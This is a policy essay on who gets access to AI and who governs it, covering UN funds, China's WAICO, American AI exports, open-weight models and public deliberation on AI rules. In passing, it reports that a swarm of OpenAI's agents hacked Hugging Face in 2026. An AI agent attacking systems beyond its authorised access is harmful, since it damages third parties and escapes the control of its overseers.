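The two texts diverge on safety. In the American-led resolution, the Assembly calls on governments to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. It also encourages them to have systems tested before deployment, to let users and outsiders report flaws, misuse and incidents, and to invest in security. These requests apply only "where appropriate" and in line with national priorities. The text has nothing specific on the most severe risks, such as help with weapons or loss of control over AI systems. The closest it comes is a mention of "accidents and compound threats from malicious actors".

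The Chinese-led resolution deals with safety mainly in its preamble, where the Assembly gives its reasons. In the numbered paragraphs, the Assembly asks governments to minimise risks, counter bias and consider "the benefits and risks" of scaling up open-source AI, but it does not ask them to test anything or report incidents.

The later resolution reaffirms the earlier one, so the requests about testing still stand, and China's defenders can argue that a text on capacity building need not repeat them. That is a fair reply to the charge that China replaced safety with access. It is less convincing as a defence of the text's content, because poorer countries also lack the ability to test AI systems, and the resolution could have listed that ability along with the laboratories and workshops.

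### The Global Digital Compact and a fund without money

In September 2024 the UN's members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. In it they committed to promoting digital public infrastructure that is safe and respects rights. They were more careful about money for AI, and asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" for capacity building, taking into account a proposal for a Global Fund on AI from his expert advisory body. The UN now marks this task as completed, meaning the Secretary-General has delivered a report on the options.

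The UN Secretary-General's report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) sorts countries into five tiers. Countries in tier 0 have unreliable electricity and internet connections, few data sets and hardly any experts, while those in tier 4 can train large models themselves. In 2024, 59% of UN members and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

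The fund would concentrate on tier 0. Each country would get what the report calls a "minimum irreducible" capacity: some computing power, relevant data, trained people, the ability to adapt existing models, a national strategy and working links with other countries. Guterres and his staff estimate that an initial $1 billion to $3 billion could move a group of countries up to tier 1 in two to four years. A tier 1 country has basic computing in its universities or ministries, runs pilot projects in fields like health and farming, and can negotiate effectively over AI rules. Capacity building here therefore includes some of the means of governing AI as well as using it.

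Donors, UN agencies and representatives of the beneficiaries would share control through a steering committee, and independent experts would assess the projects. One option is to release money only when a country reaches agreed milestones, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. That fund has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002.

The difficulty is who would pay. The report suggests ordinary donations and a voluntary contribution from large technology platforms of 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of their transactions. Raising 1 billion dollars this way would require 2 trillion dollars of transactions at the higher rate and 10 trillion at the lower one. The precedent is an airline ticket charge that has raised over 2.5 billion dollars since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. But raising that much took nearly two decades, and passengers cannot opt out of the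 charge, whereas a company could stop donating at any time. The report's other ideas include bonds backed by long-term pledges from donor governments, and cancelling a country's debts if it spends an equivalent amount on AI.

In New Delhi in February 2026, seventeen months after the Compact, Guterres was still calling for the fund to be established. He said the future of AI could not be "left to the whims of a few billionaires", according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). He described his target of 3 billion dollars as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to the summary of his speech in United Nations in India's *India AI Impact Summit*. It is unclear whether any government has pledged money to the fund since then.

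The UN does publish accounts for a much smaller fund, the Digital Cooperation Fund, set up in 2023. Donors had paid 8.58 million dollars into it by the end of 2025, including only 1.42 million in 2025, according to the UNDP's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026). Total commitments were 8.6 million in March 2026, or about 0.3% of what Guterres wants for the Global Fund. The donors include Germany, Italy, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and the Gates Foundation.

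Still, this small fund supports a good example of combining access with safeguards. The Digital Cooperation Fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026) describes governments in 2025 introducing digital public infrastructure faster than the rules to govern it. A UN team responded with a framework of more than 250 good practices to guard against dangers such as built-in surveillance and the exclusion of marginalised groups. Nine countries are applying it and sixteen more have asked for help. The team is seeking 4 million dollars for the next stage, which is little compared with the cost of computing power. However, the framework concerns identity and payment systems more than AI, and the fund's figures show how many governments use it but not whether it has made anyone safer.

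Other announcements involve much larger sums. For instance, a summit on AI in Africa resolved in 2025 to set up a $60 billion fund. The Secretary-General's report warns that in several such cases nobody has clearly identified where the money will come from.

### China's offer: training, open models and a new organisation

In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang announced China's plan for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai, as China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reports. The government also published a Global AI Governance Action Plan there. It combines help for developing countries, such as training and joint laboratories, with calls for risk testing and for countries to share information about threats. The plan therefore covers safety, but it is a statement of policy and is not binding.

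Li warned delegates, many of them from developing countries, about an AI "monopoly" and offered them training, research partnerships and open-source models, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. The training and partnerships spread the ability to develop AI, and the models spread both its use and its development. China, which is itself short of advanced processors, did not offer to supply large numbers of them.

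A year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the organisation's founding agreement. They include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, as well as 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that eight more joined soon afterwards.

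WAICO is legally more substantial than anything the New Delhi summit produced. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026), although Guterres attended the signing. In August, after its members had joined, it had a headquarters in Shanghai but was still settling its leadership and governance.

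Chinese officials and media argue for the organisation on grounds of openness and sovereignty. Openness means that any state can join and that people can download Chinese models freely, which supporters contrast with US restrictions on exports of advanced chips and model weights. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, a commentary on Chinese policy, presents these as the two paths between which the world can choose. Sovereignty means that every government gets a seat regardless of its wealth. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, calls the organisation a response to the Global South's demand to bridge the digital divide, based on "extensive consultation and joint contribution for shared benefit".

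These arguments have some merit, because a government that has downloaded a model can keep running it after a quarrel with Beijing. But an equal seat for each government does not guarantee equal influence. China proposed the organisation, hosts it and has by far the strongest AI industry among its known members, so it will be hard to outvote in practice. Caixin Global, itself a Chinese publication, sees WAICO as a sign of Beijing's ambition to lead on global AI standards and infrastructure.

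### The American offer: technology for sale

Three days before Li's speech, President Donald Trump ordered his administration to promote exports of the American "AI technology stack". A full-stack package includes chips and servers, data systems, AI models, security software and cloud services, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce launches American AI Exports Program*. Groups of American companies assemble these packages, and the government promotes the ones it selects to foreign buyers. The groups also get faster export licence reviews and priority access to federal credit, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. launches call for proposals for American AI Exports Program*.

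The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026) reports that industry had submitted 78 applications by the time the first call closed in the summer of 2026. These offers to sell show that industry was keen, but they do not show that any developing country has bought.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, made the case for the programme to the New Delhi summit. *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) defines sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people". Kratsios argued that no country can build everything itself, so a government that insists on self-sufficiency will fall behind while it waits. He said governments should buy the best components now while their own companies develop.

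He acknowledged that developing countries lack both money and technical skills, and announced help with both. Several American agencies have started programmes to finance AI imports, and the Treasury is setting up a fund at the World Bank. Volunteers in a new Tech Prosperity Corps will help governments get the systems working. Under a National Champions Initiative, the Commerce Department will include partner countries' leading AI companies in the export packages, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

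In the same speech Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," but his government endorsed the summit declaration. These positions are fairly easy to reconcile because the declaration creates no institution with power over anyone, and its language on affordable access suits a country that wants to sell AI abroad. Kratsios also hoped that the pursuit of sovereignty would lead to "bilateral diplomacy", and the United States and India agreed a declaration of their own that month. Washington was prepared to cooperate on AI, including through the World Bank, as long as nobody gained authority over American companies.

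Kratsios used the needs of poorer countries as an argument against safety policy. He said that concentrating on "safety and speculative risks" protects established companies and "isolates developing countries from full participation in the AI economy". His best evidence was the previous administration's "diffusion framework", a set of export rules that he said had put partners such as India in a second tier. India had good reason to resent these rules, which the United States adopted on its own and repealed under the next administration. They show that unilateral restrictions can cut countries off from technology, but they are weak evidence against international testing or incident reporting, which would not by themselves stop anyone from buying a chip.

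In both March 2024 and 2026, the United States told developing countries that it wanted them to have AI. In 2024 it also asked for testing and incident reporting, but in 2026 its envoy treated concern about the risks those measures address as an obstacle. This matters for the displacement claim because the demand for access was present in both years and so cannot by itself explain the change. A new administration in Washington is the more obvious cause, although the language of access gave that administration a sympathetic way to present its policy.

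The position has also persisted after serious incidents. In September 2026, two months after a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Kratsios told the council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

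### Buying access and sharing resources

| | Proposed UN fund | Chinese offer, including WAICO | American exports programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it spreads | Basic computing power, data, skills, adaptable models, national strategies | Training, research partnerships, open-source models | Packages of chips, models, cloud services and applications |
| Who pays | Governments, charities and companies that volunteer | Unclear for WAICO | The buyer, with American public finance and a World Bank fund |
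| Who keeps control | Donors, UN agencies and recipients jointly; each country leads its own projects | Recipients run the models they download; Chinese developers decide on new versions | Buyers own the infrastructure; American companies and licensing officials control further supplies |
| Safety conditions | Expert assessment and public reporting, but no required tests for severe risks | Safety is a stated aim; WAICO's rules were unsettled in August 2026 | Export licences; security software in the package |

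A health ministry in a poor country that wanted to use AI to read X-rays could borrow money to buy an American package. It would own a data centre and could run it without asking permission, but it would have to repay the loan even if the machines stood idle, as most of India's subsidised processors reportedly do. It could instead apply for time on a shared computing pool. That would cost little and leave no debt, but a committee would weigh its request against others, and the service would last only as long as donors kept paying.

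A purchase therefore gives the recipient more control over the machines and more of the financial risk. It suits a middle-income country with a budget, engineers and a clear use in mind. The Secretary-General's report notes that countries in tiers 0 and 1 find it extremely hard to raise private loans. It recommends that they combine a small amount of local computing with cloud services, paid for from taxes, aid or philanthropy. American public finance could provide some of this money, especially through the Millennium Challenge Corporation, an aid agency that normally gives grants. But the American programme is meant to help countries import American products, and it offers little to a ministry that would do better with a shared pool.

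The difference also affects safety. An export licence lets officials restrict who may have the technology, but it does not require anyone to check whether the X-ray system misses tumours or whether the underlying model can help an attacker. The managers of a shared pool could make such checks a condition of use, since they approve each project and can withdraw access later. The UN proposal does not fully use this opportunity. Its assessors would judge whether projects build capacity, but the report does not require anyone to test models for severe risks.

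### Dependence, and what recipient governments want

Each of these offers could leave countries dependent on whoever makes it. Guterres warns in his report that without deliberate help many countries will become "merely consumers of, or resource providers for" technology designed elsewhere. More than 60 leaders from government, business and philanthropy discussed the same worry at the UAE's mission to the UN in September 2026. A white paper launched there found that AI attracted 61% of the world's venture capital in 2025 but that under 1% of AI investment went towards social impact (Gulf News, *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind*, 2026).

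Kratsios denies that the United States wants to lock customers in. "They build it; it's yours," he said of American companies and the infrastructure they sell. He added that buyers can adapt open American models to their own languages and keep sensitive data within their borders. Local adaptation is badly needed, according to figures that Gulf News cites from a Gates Foundation report. Leading speech-recognition systems make errors less than 6% of the time in English and more than 60% in Yoruba, which tens of millions of people in West Africa speak.

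But a country that owns its chips still depends on the company that makes the next generation of them and on the officials who license their export. Kratsios, one of the programme's managers, told the summit that America was not interested in "imposing global standards". In a statement from the International Trade Administration, his colleague William Kimmitt of the Commerce Department said he wanted the next generation of the world's AI infrastructure to be "built on American technology, standards, and values". Kimmitt's account is probably the better guide for a buyer, because it explains why the American government is willing to help with the cost.

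American officials make a similar complaint about China. Kratsios promised models without "embedded political orthodoxies" and supply chains with fewer "backdoors", presumably referring to Chinese products. China answers that its organisation works by consultation and that its models are open. The second point is stronger because a country can inspect how an open-weight model behaves and retrain it. Like Sarvam's customers in India, however, it would still rely on the Chinese developer for new versions.

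The UN seems the least likely to create dependence, since it has nothing to sell. But its report proposes that companies provide cheap or non-profit services in return for "access to emerging markets and talent pools". Cloud companies often use free trials to win customers, and these services could work the same way. The report's safeguards are that recipients must request the help, that commercial interests must not dominate the fund's advisory group, and that the fund could close once it meets its goals. But a fund that depends on voluntary contributions may find it hard to refuse a large donor's terms.

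Recipient governments have mostly expressed their views by signing up to several offers at once. Brazil and Serbia were among the initial sponsors of the American-led resolution in 2024 and became founding members of WAICO in 2026. Kenya also sponsored the resolution and later co-chaired India's working group on AI resources. In NBC News' *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, said India was the country most confidently rejecting the idea of AI as a race between the United States and China.

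According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, delegations from 163 countries attended the UN's Global Dialogue on AI in July 2026, and the co-chairs' summary stressed the need to move beyond access towards the capacity to "develop, shape and govern AI". A co-chairs' summary plays down disagreement, but this one fits what Saurabh Garg said about countries wanting agency as well as access. None of the three offers clearly provides that capacity. The UN's plan comes closest because it would train regulators and negotiators, but it has the least money behind it.

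Few governments seem to want complete independence. Brookings found that many panellists in New Delhi accepted that the scale of the largest models was out of reach and preferred to focus on particular national needs. A country with some money and expertise would be sensible to avoid relying on a single supplier, for example by running a Chinese open-weight model on American chips with staff trained through the UN. The poorest countries will find this much harder. A government with one small data centre and a handful of engineers may have to accept the first offer it gets, and will be least able to check what it has been given.

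## The case for open models as democratisation

Supporters of open models think that even a government with one small data centre doesn't have to take the first offer it gets, because it can download a capable open-weight model without paying the developer, adapt it, and run it for as long as it likes. *Openness in AI development* (Giandana Gigena, 2026), written for the digital rights group Access Now, presents openness as a way to give people more agency over AI and, in the long run, independence. Companies and governments with very different interests now make much the same case.

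### What a download allows

Suppose an agriculture ministry wants a chatbot for farmers who speak a language that the large AI companies neglect. Its engineers download an open-weight model and train it a little further on several thousand real questions with answers from the ministry's advisers. This process, called fine-tuning, adjusts the existing weights and costs far less than building a model from scratch. The ministry can then run the result on its own machines, so the farmers' questions never leave the country.

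The ministry may find adapting the model harder than getting it. Gaurav Sharma describes the difficulty in a chapter of *Democratising AI: Towards Open, Decentralised AI Ecosystems* (Chandola and Sarma, 2026), a volume from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. He writes that language, food and dress change every few kilometres in India, and that a chatbot can easily misread a question from a farmer with little schooling. He also complains that India's public datasets need to be updated and made machine-readable.

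Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes people who already run AI on their own terms. Farmers in East Africa photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, from a model small enough to fit on the handset. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. "They own it, and that is the whole idea," writes Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes Firefox and has long campaigned for open software. The New Zealand case is less simple than he suggests, because local control there depends on leaving some things closed. The broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them.

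The second part of the argument is that open models allow the outside scrutiny that Seger and colleagues describe. A downloaded copy stays the same, so one university can repeat another's tests on it, whereas a company can change its hosted model at any time.

Independence is the third part, and two events in the summer of 2026 illustrate it. Hugging Face said it had used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself against the hack by OpenAI's agents. Closed models restrict cybersecurity work, as The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) explains, and the victim of an attack has no time to apply for an exemption. Then in August, DeepSeek raised its list prices for output to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the old level, by Mozilla's figures. Customers of a closed model must pay such an increase or switch models and test everything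 again. With open weights, they can keep the same model and run it themselves or have another company run it.

### Steps from closed to open

People often say "open source" when they mean only that the weights are available. Access ranges from models known only to a few developers to models that the public can download in full.

| Form of release | What an outside user can do | What the developer still controls |
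|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, and may not know the model exists | Everything |
| Hosted access, through a website or a link between programs (an API) | Ask questions and build products on the answers | Price, rules of use, updates and whether the service continues |
| Download for approved applicants | Run, study and modify a copy | Who gets a copy and on what terms |
| Open weights | Run, study and fine-tune a copy without applying | The licence, later versions and knowledge of the training data |
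| Fully open: weights, data, code and documentation | All of this, and rebuild the model, given enough computing power | Later versions |

Users gain the most independence when they can download a model's weights. Some companies have let customers fine-tune closed models, but only on the company's machines and for as long as the company offers the service. The step from open weights to full openness matters more to researchers. Without access to the training data, outsiders cannot tell which Yoruba texts a model was trained on, or whether it was also trained on the questions in a test it passed.

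Few developers of open models describe their training data in enough detail for someone else to build a similar model. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, asks for this, but Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided it. A Swiss public consortium has shown that it is possible by training a national model on public supercomputers and releasing the weights, the data and the training code.

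Withholding code can fail to restrict access, as Meta's vetting of LLaMA applicants did. Google researchers published a method for imitating visual styles but withheld the code for fear of misuse. Seger and colleagues report that one person reproduced it in 11 days using Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download, and then released that version openly.

### Companies that give models away

Mistral, a French developer, tells businesses that open models give them control. Its vice president of science, Pierre Stock, says in CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) that companies in regulated industries such as finance are especially keen on open models because they can build cybersecurity defences that suit their own needs, giving them what he calls "their own solution".

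Meta has changed course twice. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open source "necessary for a positive AI future", but by July 2025 he was promising to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", citing the risks of very advanced AI (Fortune, 2025). Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* instead attributes the change to the poor reception of the Llama 4 models. The company then released closed models for a time.

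In August 2026 Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a model small enough for a laptop. The same day, Zuckerberg rejected the idea that "the only safe path is an extreme concentration of power" in an essay published by Meta, *The Future is for Everyone*. In October Meta released a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). It can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*, but serving many users takes far more equipment and expertise.

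Zuckerberg would not give "everyone" access to advanced chips. He opposes restrictions on foreign open models, but he wants the United States to keep its export controls on those chips to slow China down, as Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model* reports. In the terms of the New Delhi declaration, he supports free access to one foundational AI resource, model weights, but opposes access to another, advanced chips, for a large part of the world's population.

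### Governments: open, with reservations

The American government's written policy has supported open models since its AI Action Plan of July 2025. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in August 2026 that they have a "tremendous role" (The Straits Times, *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*). Officials had just told American companies that open-weight models, including Chinese ones, would be exempt from the administration's voluntary testing programme. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose models are closed, had wanted mandatory reviews for both open and closed models.

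Yet the same administration had spent weeks considering sanctions on Chinese makers of open models, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them. It shelved these ideas after industry protests and turned to making American models more competitive, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, adds that the White House left open-weight AI off its list of 15 technologies critical to national security. The omission proves little, because a government can support a technology without listing it. The bans it considered show more clearly that Washington's policy is to help American open models win, which is a narrower aim than letting every country choose its own.

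Chinese companies lead in open models, while American companies lead in closed ones. When Premier Li Qiang offered developing countries open-source models as an answer to an AI "monopoly", he was also promoting his country's strongest export in the field. A commercial motive would not make the offer worse for recipients, because the models would work the same.

Indian policy puts more weight on avoiding lock-in, where a customer cannot leave a supplier without great expense. Chandola and Sarma describe the IndiaAI Mission as committed to openness from cloud platforms to foundation models, partly for this reason. Before the mission began, India's 2023 G20 task force on digital public infrastructure had already recommended the "publication of open models" along with open datasets and reusable tools. The government also wants models built by Indians, and the complaints about Sarvam show that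 some of the government's supporters don't consider a downloaded Chinese model an adequate substitute.

### From Paris to New Delhi

France has backed open AI mainly with money. It paid for the BLOOM project, and at the Paris summit in February 2025 it helped launch Current AI, a non-profit that wants to build a "public option" for AI, open and free to anyone. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* that the French government contributed 100 million euros. The Ford and MacArthur foundations, Google DeepMind and the software company Salesforce also contributed. Total commitments have passed 400 million dollars, and Current AI hopes to raise 2.5 billion over five years.

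Its chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, compares the goal to the World Wide Web and stresses that the backers are "not investors, they're funders", so unlike a start-up's investors, they expect no financial return. But funders can still have an interest in what an organisation does, and DeepMind's parent, Google, sells closed models.

Current AI has been slow to produce results. In July 2026, seventeen months after its launch, it had only just started spending, although it had prepared its open language device for the New Delhi summit. Its funding is also small compared with the spending of the companies it wants to offer an alternative to. Meta could spend as much as $145 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, or almost $400 million a day. Current AI can't compete with that by training frontier models. It might do more good with speech recordings and small models for languages that no company finds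 profitable, since Gaurav Sharma identifies a shortage of such data. Even so, it remains the most substantial thing the summit series has produced for open AI, because it has a budget.

The New Delhi declaration is much vaguer. In the version published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, the governments say that "open-source AI applications and other accessible AI approaches, where appropriate", can help AI systems spread and adapt. "Where appropriate" lets each government decide when openness is suitable, and the governments commit to nothing by saying that these approaches "can" help. "Applications" is also an odd choice, because a farming app can be open source even if it sends every question to a closed model. "Other accessible AI approaches" could cover any cheap AI subscription.

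The sentence is in the section on economic growth, so the governments did not name open models among the resources they wanted to democratise. This vagueness probably helped the United States and China endorse the same text despite their opposite commercial interests. Lokendra Sharma (2026) still welcomes the wording in *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines*, written for the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank. Sharma argues that countries gain more in the long run from spreading a general-purpose technology than from inventing it, and that openness helps it spread. The economic argument is plausible, but Sharma reads more of a policy into the declaration than its words contain.

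### What stays concentrated

The best-known critics of open AI think the word "open" misleads even when a model's weights are freely available. *Open (For Business)* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2023) found that the term had no agreed definition in AI and often expressed an aspiration or a marketing claim more than a technical fact. A later article in *Nature*, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2024), argues that people wrongly apply what they know about free software to AI, and so overlook how few companies dominate the industry.

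The difference between models and ordinary software explains most of the disagreement. A programmer with a text editor's source code can read it, change a line and rebuild the program on a laptop. A model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read in this way, and rebuilding the model takes the original data and an enormous amount of computing. The three critics say that these resources are "currently pooled in the hands of a few large tech companies" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). According to a summary of the *Nature* article, they say real openness requires developers to publish training data, weights and clear documentation, and to license the model so that others can reuse it independently and build on it.

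Chips would still be scarce even if a developer met all of these conditions. A course guide at Aalborg University in Denmark summarises the critique as three bottlenecks that remain even with maximum openness: concentrated computing power, the cost of preparing data, and companies' capture of the word "open". It asks students whether Danish public bodies should prefer open-source AI when they buy.

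Open release can even strengthen large companies. Outsiders who build on a company's model find its faults and write tools for it without pay, and the company can use what they learn in its next product. Many of them will also run the model on machines rented from one of the big cloud providers. The dispute in Washington fits this pattern. According to The Decoder, executives from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta argued against restrictions. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft and Google rent out computing power, so all three can profit from a model that someone else gives away. OpenAI and Anthropic, which wanted restrictions on their Chinese rivals, had just as much money at stake. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and considered it mostly a matter of money and market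 power.

Distribution is concentrated too. OpenRouter is a neutral marketplace that passes developers' requests on to models from many companies. In August 2026, eight of its ten most used models had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of the eight. That month DeepSeek overtook Google, which had led for 51 weeks, as the developer receiving the most requests. These figures from Mozilla cover only OpenRouter's traffic, which probably over-represents customers who shop around on price. They suggest that open weights have moved power from some large developers to others, which is competition but falls well short of giving everyone control over AI development. OpenRouter itself agreed in August to be bought by the payments company Stripe.

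### The value and the price of an exit

Supporters can accept nearly all of these facts and still think that the critics underrate the value of being able to download a model. A customer who can switch suppliers gets better terms even without switching. Mozilla estimates that the best open model is only slightly weaker than the best closed one and costs 60% as much, so a health ministry negotiating with a closed supplier can point to a credible alternative. Before open models came this close, it could only accept the price or do without. Widder and colleagues are right that the ministry still can't build a frontier model, but most ministries don't want to build one.

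Open models can be harder to put into use, though. Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,411 developers and found that more of them used open models (79%) than closed ones (71%), with many using both. But the share of projects that reached everyday use was 12 percentage points lower for those with open models. Mozilla blames poor tools for installing and maintaining the models more than the models' abilities. The most common complaint was the cost of computing and infrastructure. In South Asia, 31% also mentioned a lack of specialised support, compared with 22% overall. The regional results leave out Africa, where the argument that open models bring independence ought to matter most.

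Mozilla's examples don't include good evidence from public institutions in poorer countries. Its public-sector case is Switzerland, one of the richest countries in the world, and Krikorian's introduction gives neither costs nor harvests for the East African farmers. India's prices allow a rough estimate of the cost. At the subsidised rate of 65 rupees an hour, a public body could run one GPU all year for about 570,000 rupees, or 6,000 dollars. A server with eight GPUs, which can run considerably stronger models, would cost about 48,000 dollars a year. At the international rates Jain quotes, it would cost at least three times as much.

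Most national ministries can afford these sums, though not every district hospital can. The sums leave out the salaries of the engineers who fine-tune, run and repair the model, and such engineers are scarce in the countries that most need an alternative. A ministry without engineers can pay a local company to do the work, as Sarvam's customers do in India. It then depends on that company, but it can take the same model to a competitor if the country has one.

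But the ministry still relies on the original developer for new versions, whichever company it pays, and the developer may stop publishing them. Meta stopped after one badly received release and started again when the market changed. DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals could do the same, and governments that had built their services on free weights would have no say in the decision.

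## Democratisation as a say in decisions about AI

Some researchers would reserve the word "democratic" for AI that gives the people it affects a say in decisions such as whether to release a model. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) call a collective decision democratic if its participants are in some sense equal at an essential stage. They call AI democratic if such decisions controlled, or at least substantially influenced, how its makers developed and governed it, so open access alone would not qualify.

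### Why control might come first

Seger and colleagues put governance first partly because access is only worth having if the people affected want it and, more practically, because one actor deciding alone can do so much damage. Their example is the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, which affected everyone around the Gulf of Mexico and which people largely blame on BP's efforts to cut its own costs. AI companies in a close race have similar reasons to cut corners.

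Emad Mostaque of Stability AI used the same fear to defend open release, arguing against leaving the technology to a "centralised, unelected entity". His own company, which was also unelected, made the decision to release Stable Diffusion publicly. Publishing a model gives more people control over what happens to it next, but it doesn't give them a say in whether to publish it.

Meta's release of Muse Spark Open in October 2026 shows how the different meanings of "democratising AI" can conflict. Suppose Meta had let 500 people, chosen by lot from the countries where it expected the model to be used, decide how to release it. They might have heard from a Kenyan start-up that wanted to adapt the model for farmers, and from security specialists who expected criminals to remove its safeguards. They might then have decided that Meta should offer the model online for six months, publish a smaller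 version in the meantime, and then ask them again. Seger and colleagues call this approach staged release.

Farmers could still use the model through Meta's website, so the use of AI would be almost as democratic as under an open release. Development would be less democratic, because the start-up could not modify the full model. Profits might also become more concentrated, since people who would have run their own copy would have to pay Meta or go without. But the decision itself would be far more democratic than one made in a boardroom. Anyone who favours "democratising AI" would still have to say whether they accept this result.

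The best argument for accepting the assembly's decision is that people can reverse a refusal next year, whereas nobody can recall the weights once thousands of strangers have copies. However, six months is a long time for a small company, and the restriction would bind only Meta. If a Chinese developer published a comparable model the following week, the assembly would have achieved very little. The start-up might accept the decision as legitimate because it got a hearing, but the Chinese developer never agreed to take part.

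### The Democracy Levels framework

Most companies that consult the public fall well short of handing over a decision. Ovadya and colleagues have devised the Democracy Levels, a scale from 0 to 5 that measures how much power an organisation has transferred. It is inspired by the levels of automation for self-driving cars, where control also passes in stages from one decision-maker to another. Their running example is a set of rules on how AI systems may persuade people.

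| Level | What the public process does | How the rules on persuasion come about |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company writes them |
| 1 | Informs the decision | The public makes recommendations, which the company interprets as it likes |
| 2 | Specifies the decision | The public writes usable rules, which apply unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed in advance |
| 3 | Binds the company | The company must apply the rules unless they prove infeasible |
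| 4 | Starts automatically | An agreed event, such as the planned deployment of a new model, triggers a binding process |
| 5 | Governs itself | Public bodies that check each other also decide when and how to hold these processes |

At level 1, a company only has to ask people what they think. At level 2, it must ask for rules it can apply directly and say beforehand how it might reject them. At level 3, it loses its veto, which may require new legal or technical arrangements to make it keep its commitment. At level 4, it can no longer avoid an awkward question by not asking it. Most of the company's loss of power probably comes at levels 3 and 4. A company can also be at different levels for different decisions, for example at level 2 on releasing models and level 4 on the rules for training them.

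The levels measure only the transfer of power. Ovadya and colleagues assess the quality of the process separately, using thirteen criteria that include whether the participants represent the population, know enough about the subject and have time to deliberate. They warn against moving up the levels too fast, because a company could bind itself to a decision by badly informed people. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews what the company removes from its social networks, shows why both measures matter. Its rulings on individual posts are binding and reach level 4, but Meta did not design the board to represent the public. Its advice on general policy is not binding and reaches only level 1.

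The team that wrote the framework includes employees of Meta and of organisations that promote or run public deliberation, so some members have an interest in its success. That is a reason to be wary of the team's claim that sharing power costs companies less than regulation or lost trust would. The levels are still useful for testing companies' claims, including Meta's.

### Two experiments by AI companies

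Anthropic trains its models on a "constitution", a list of written principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. In 2023 it ran the Collective Constitutional AI experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project to see what would happen if the public wrote the list.

About 1,000 Americans, chosen to roughly represent the adult population, took part through Polis, an online platform. They could propose principles and vote on other people's, but not reply to one another. By Anthropic's count they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 34 votes each. Most statements drew broad agreement. Anthropic then removed duplicates, reworded the principles for training and built a research model on them.

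The public's constitution overlapped with the company's own by about half. Anthropic reported that the model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias than one trained on the company's, and did about as well on tests of language understanding and mathematics. The experiment suggests that public input need not make a model worse. It is weaker evidence about what a public would want after serious thought, since the participants voted without discussion and all lived in one country.

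Meta's Community Forums allow for more discussion. For its forum on generative AI in October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They used deliberative polling, in which participants answer the same survey before and after reading balanced briefing material, talking in small groups and putting questions to experts, so the organisers can see how opinions change. Most participants were willing to let chatbots draw on past conversations and behave like humans, as long as users knew about it.

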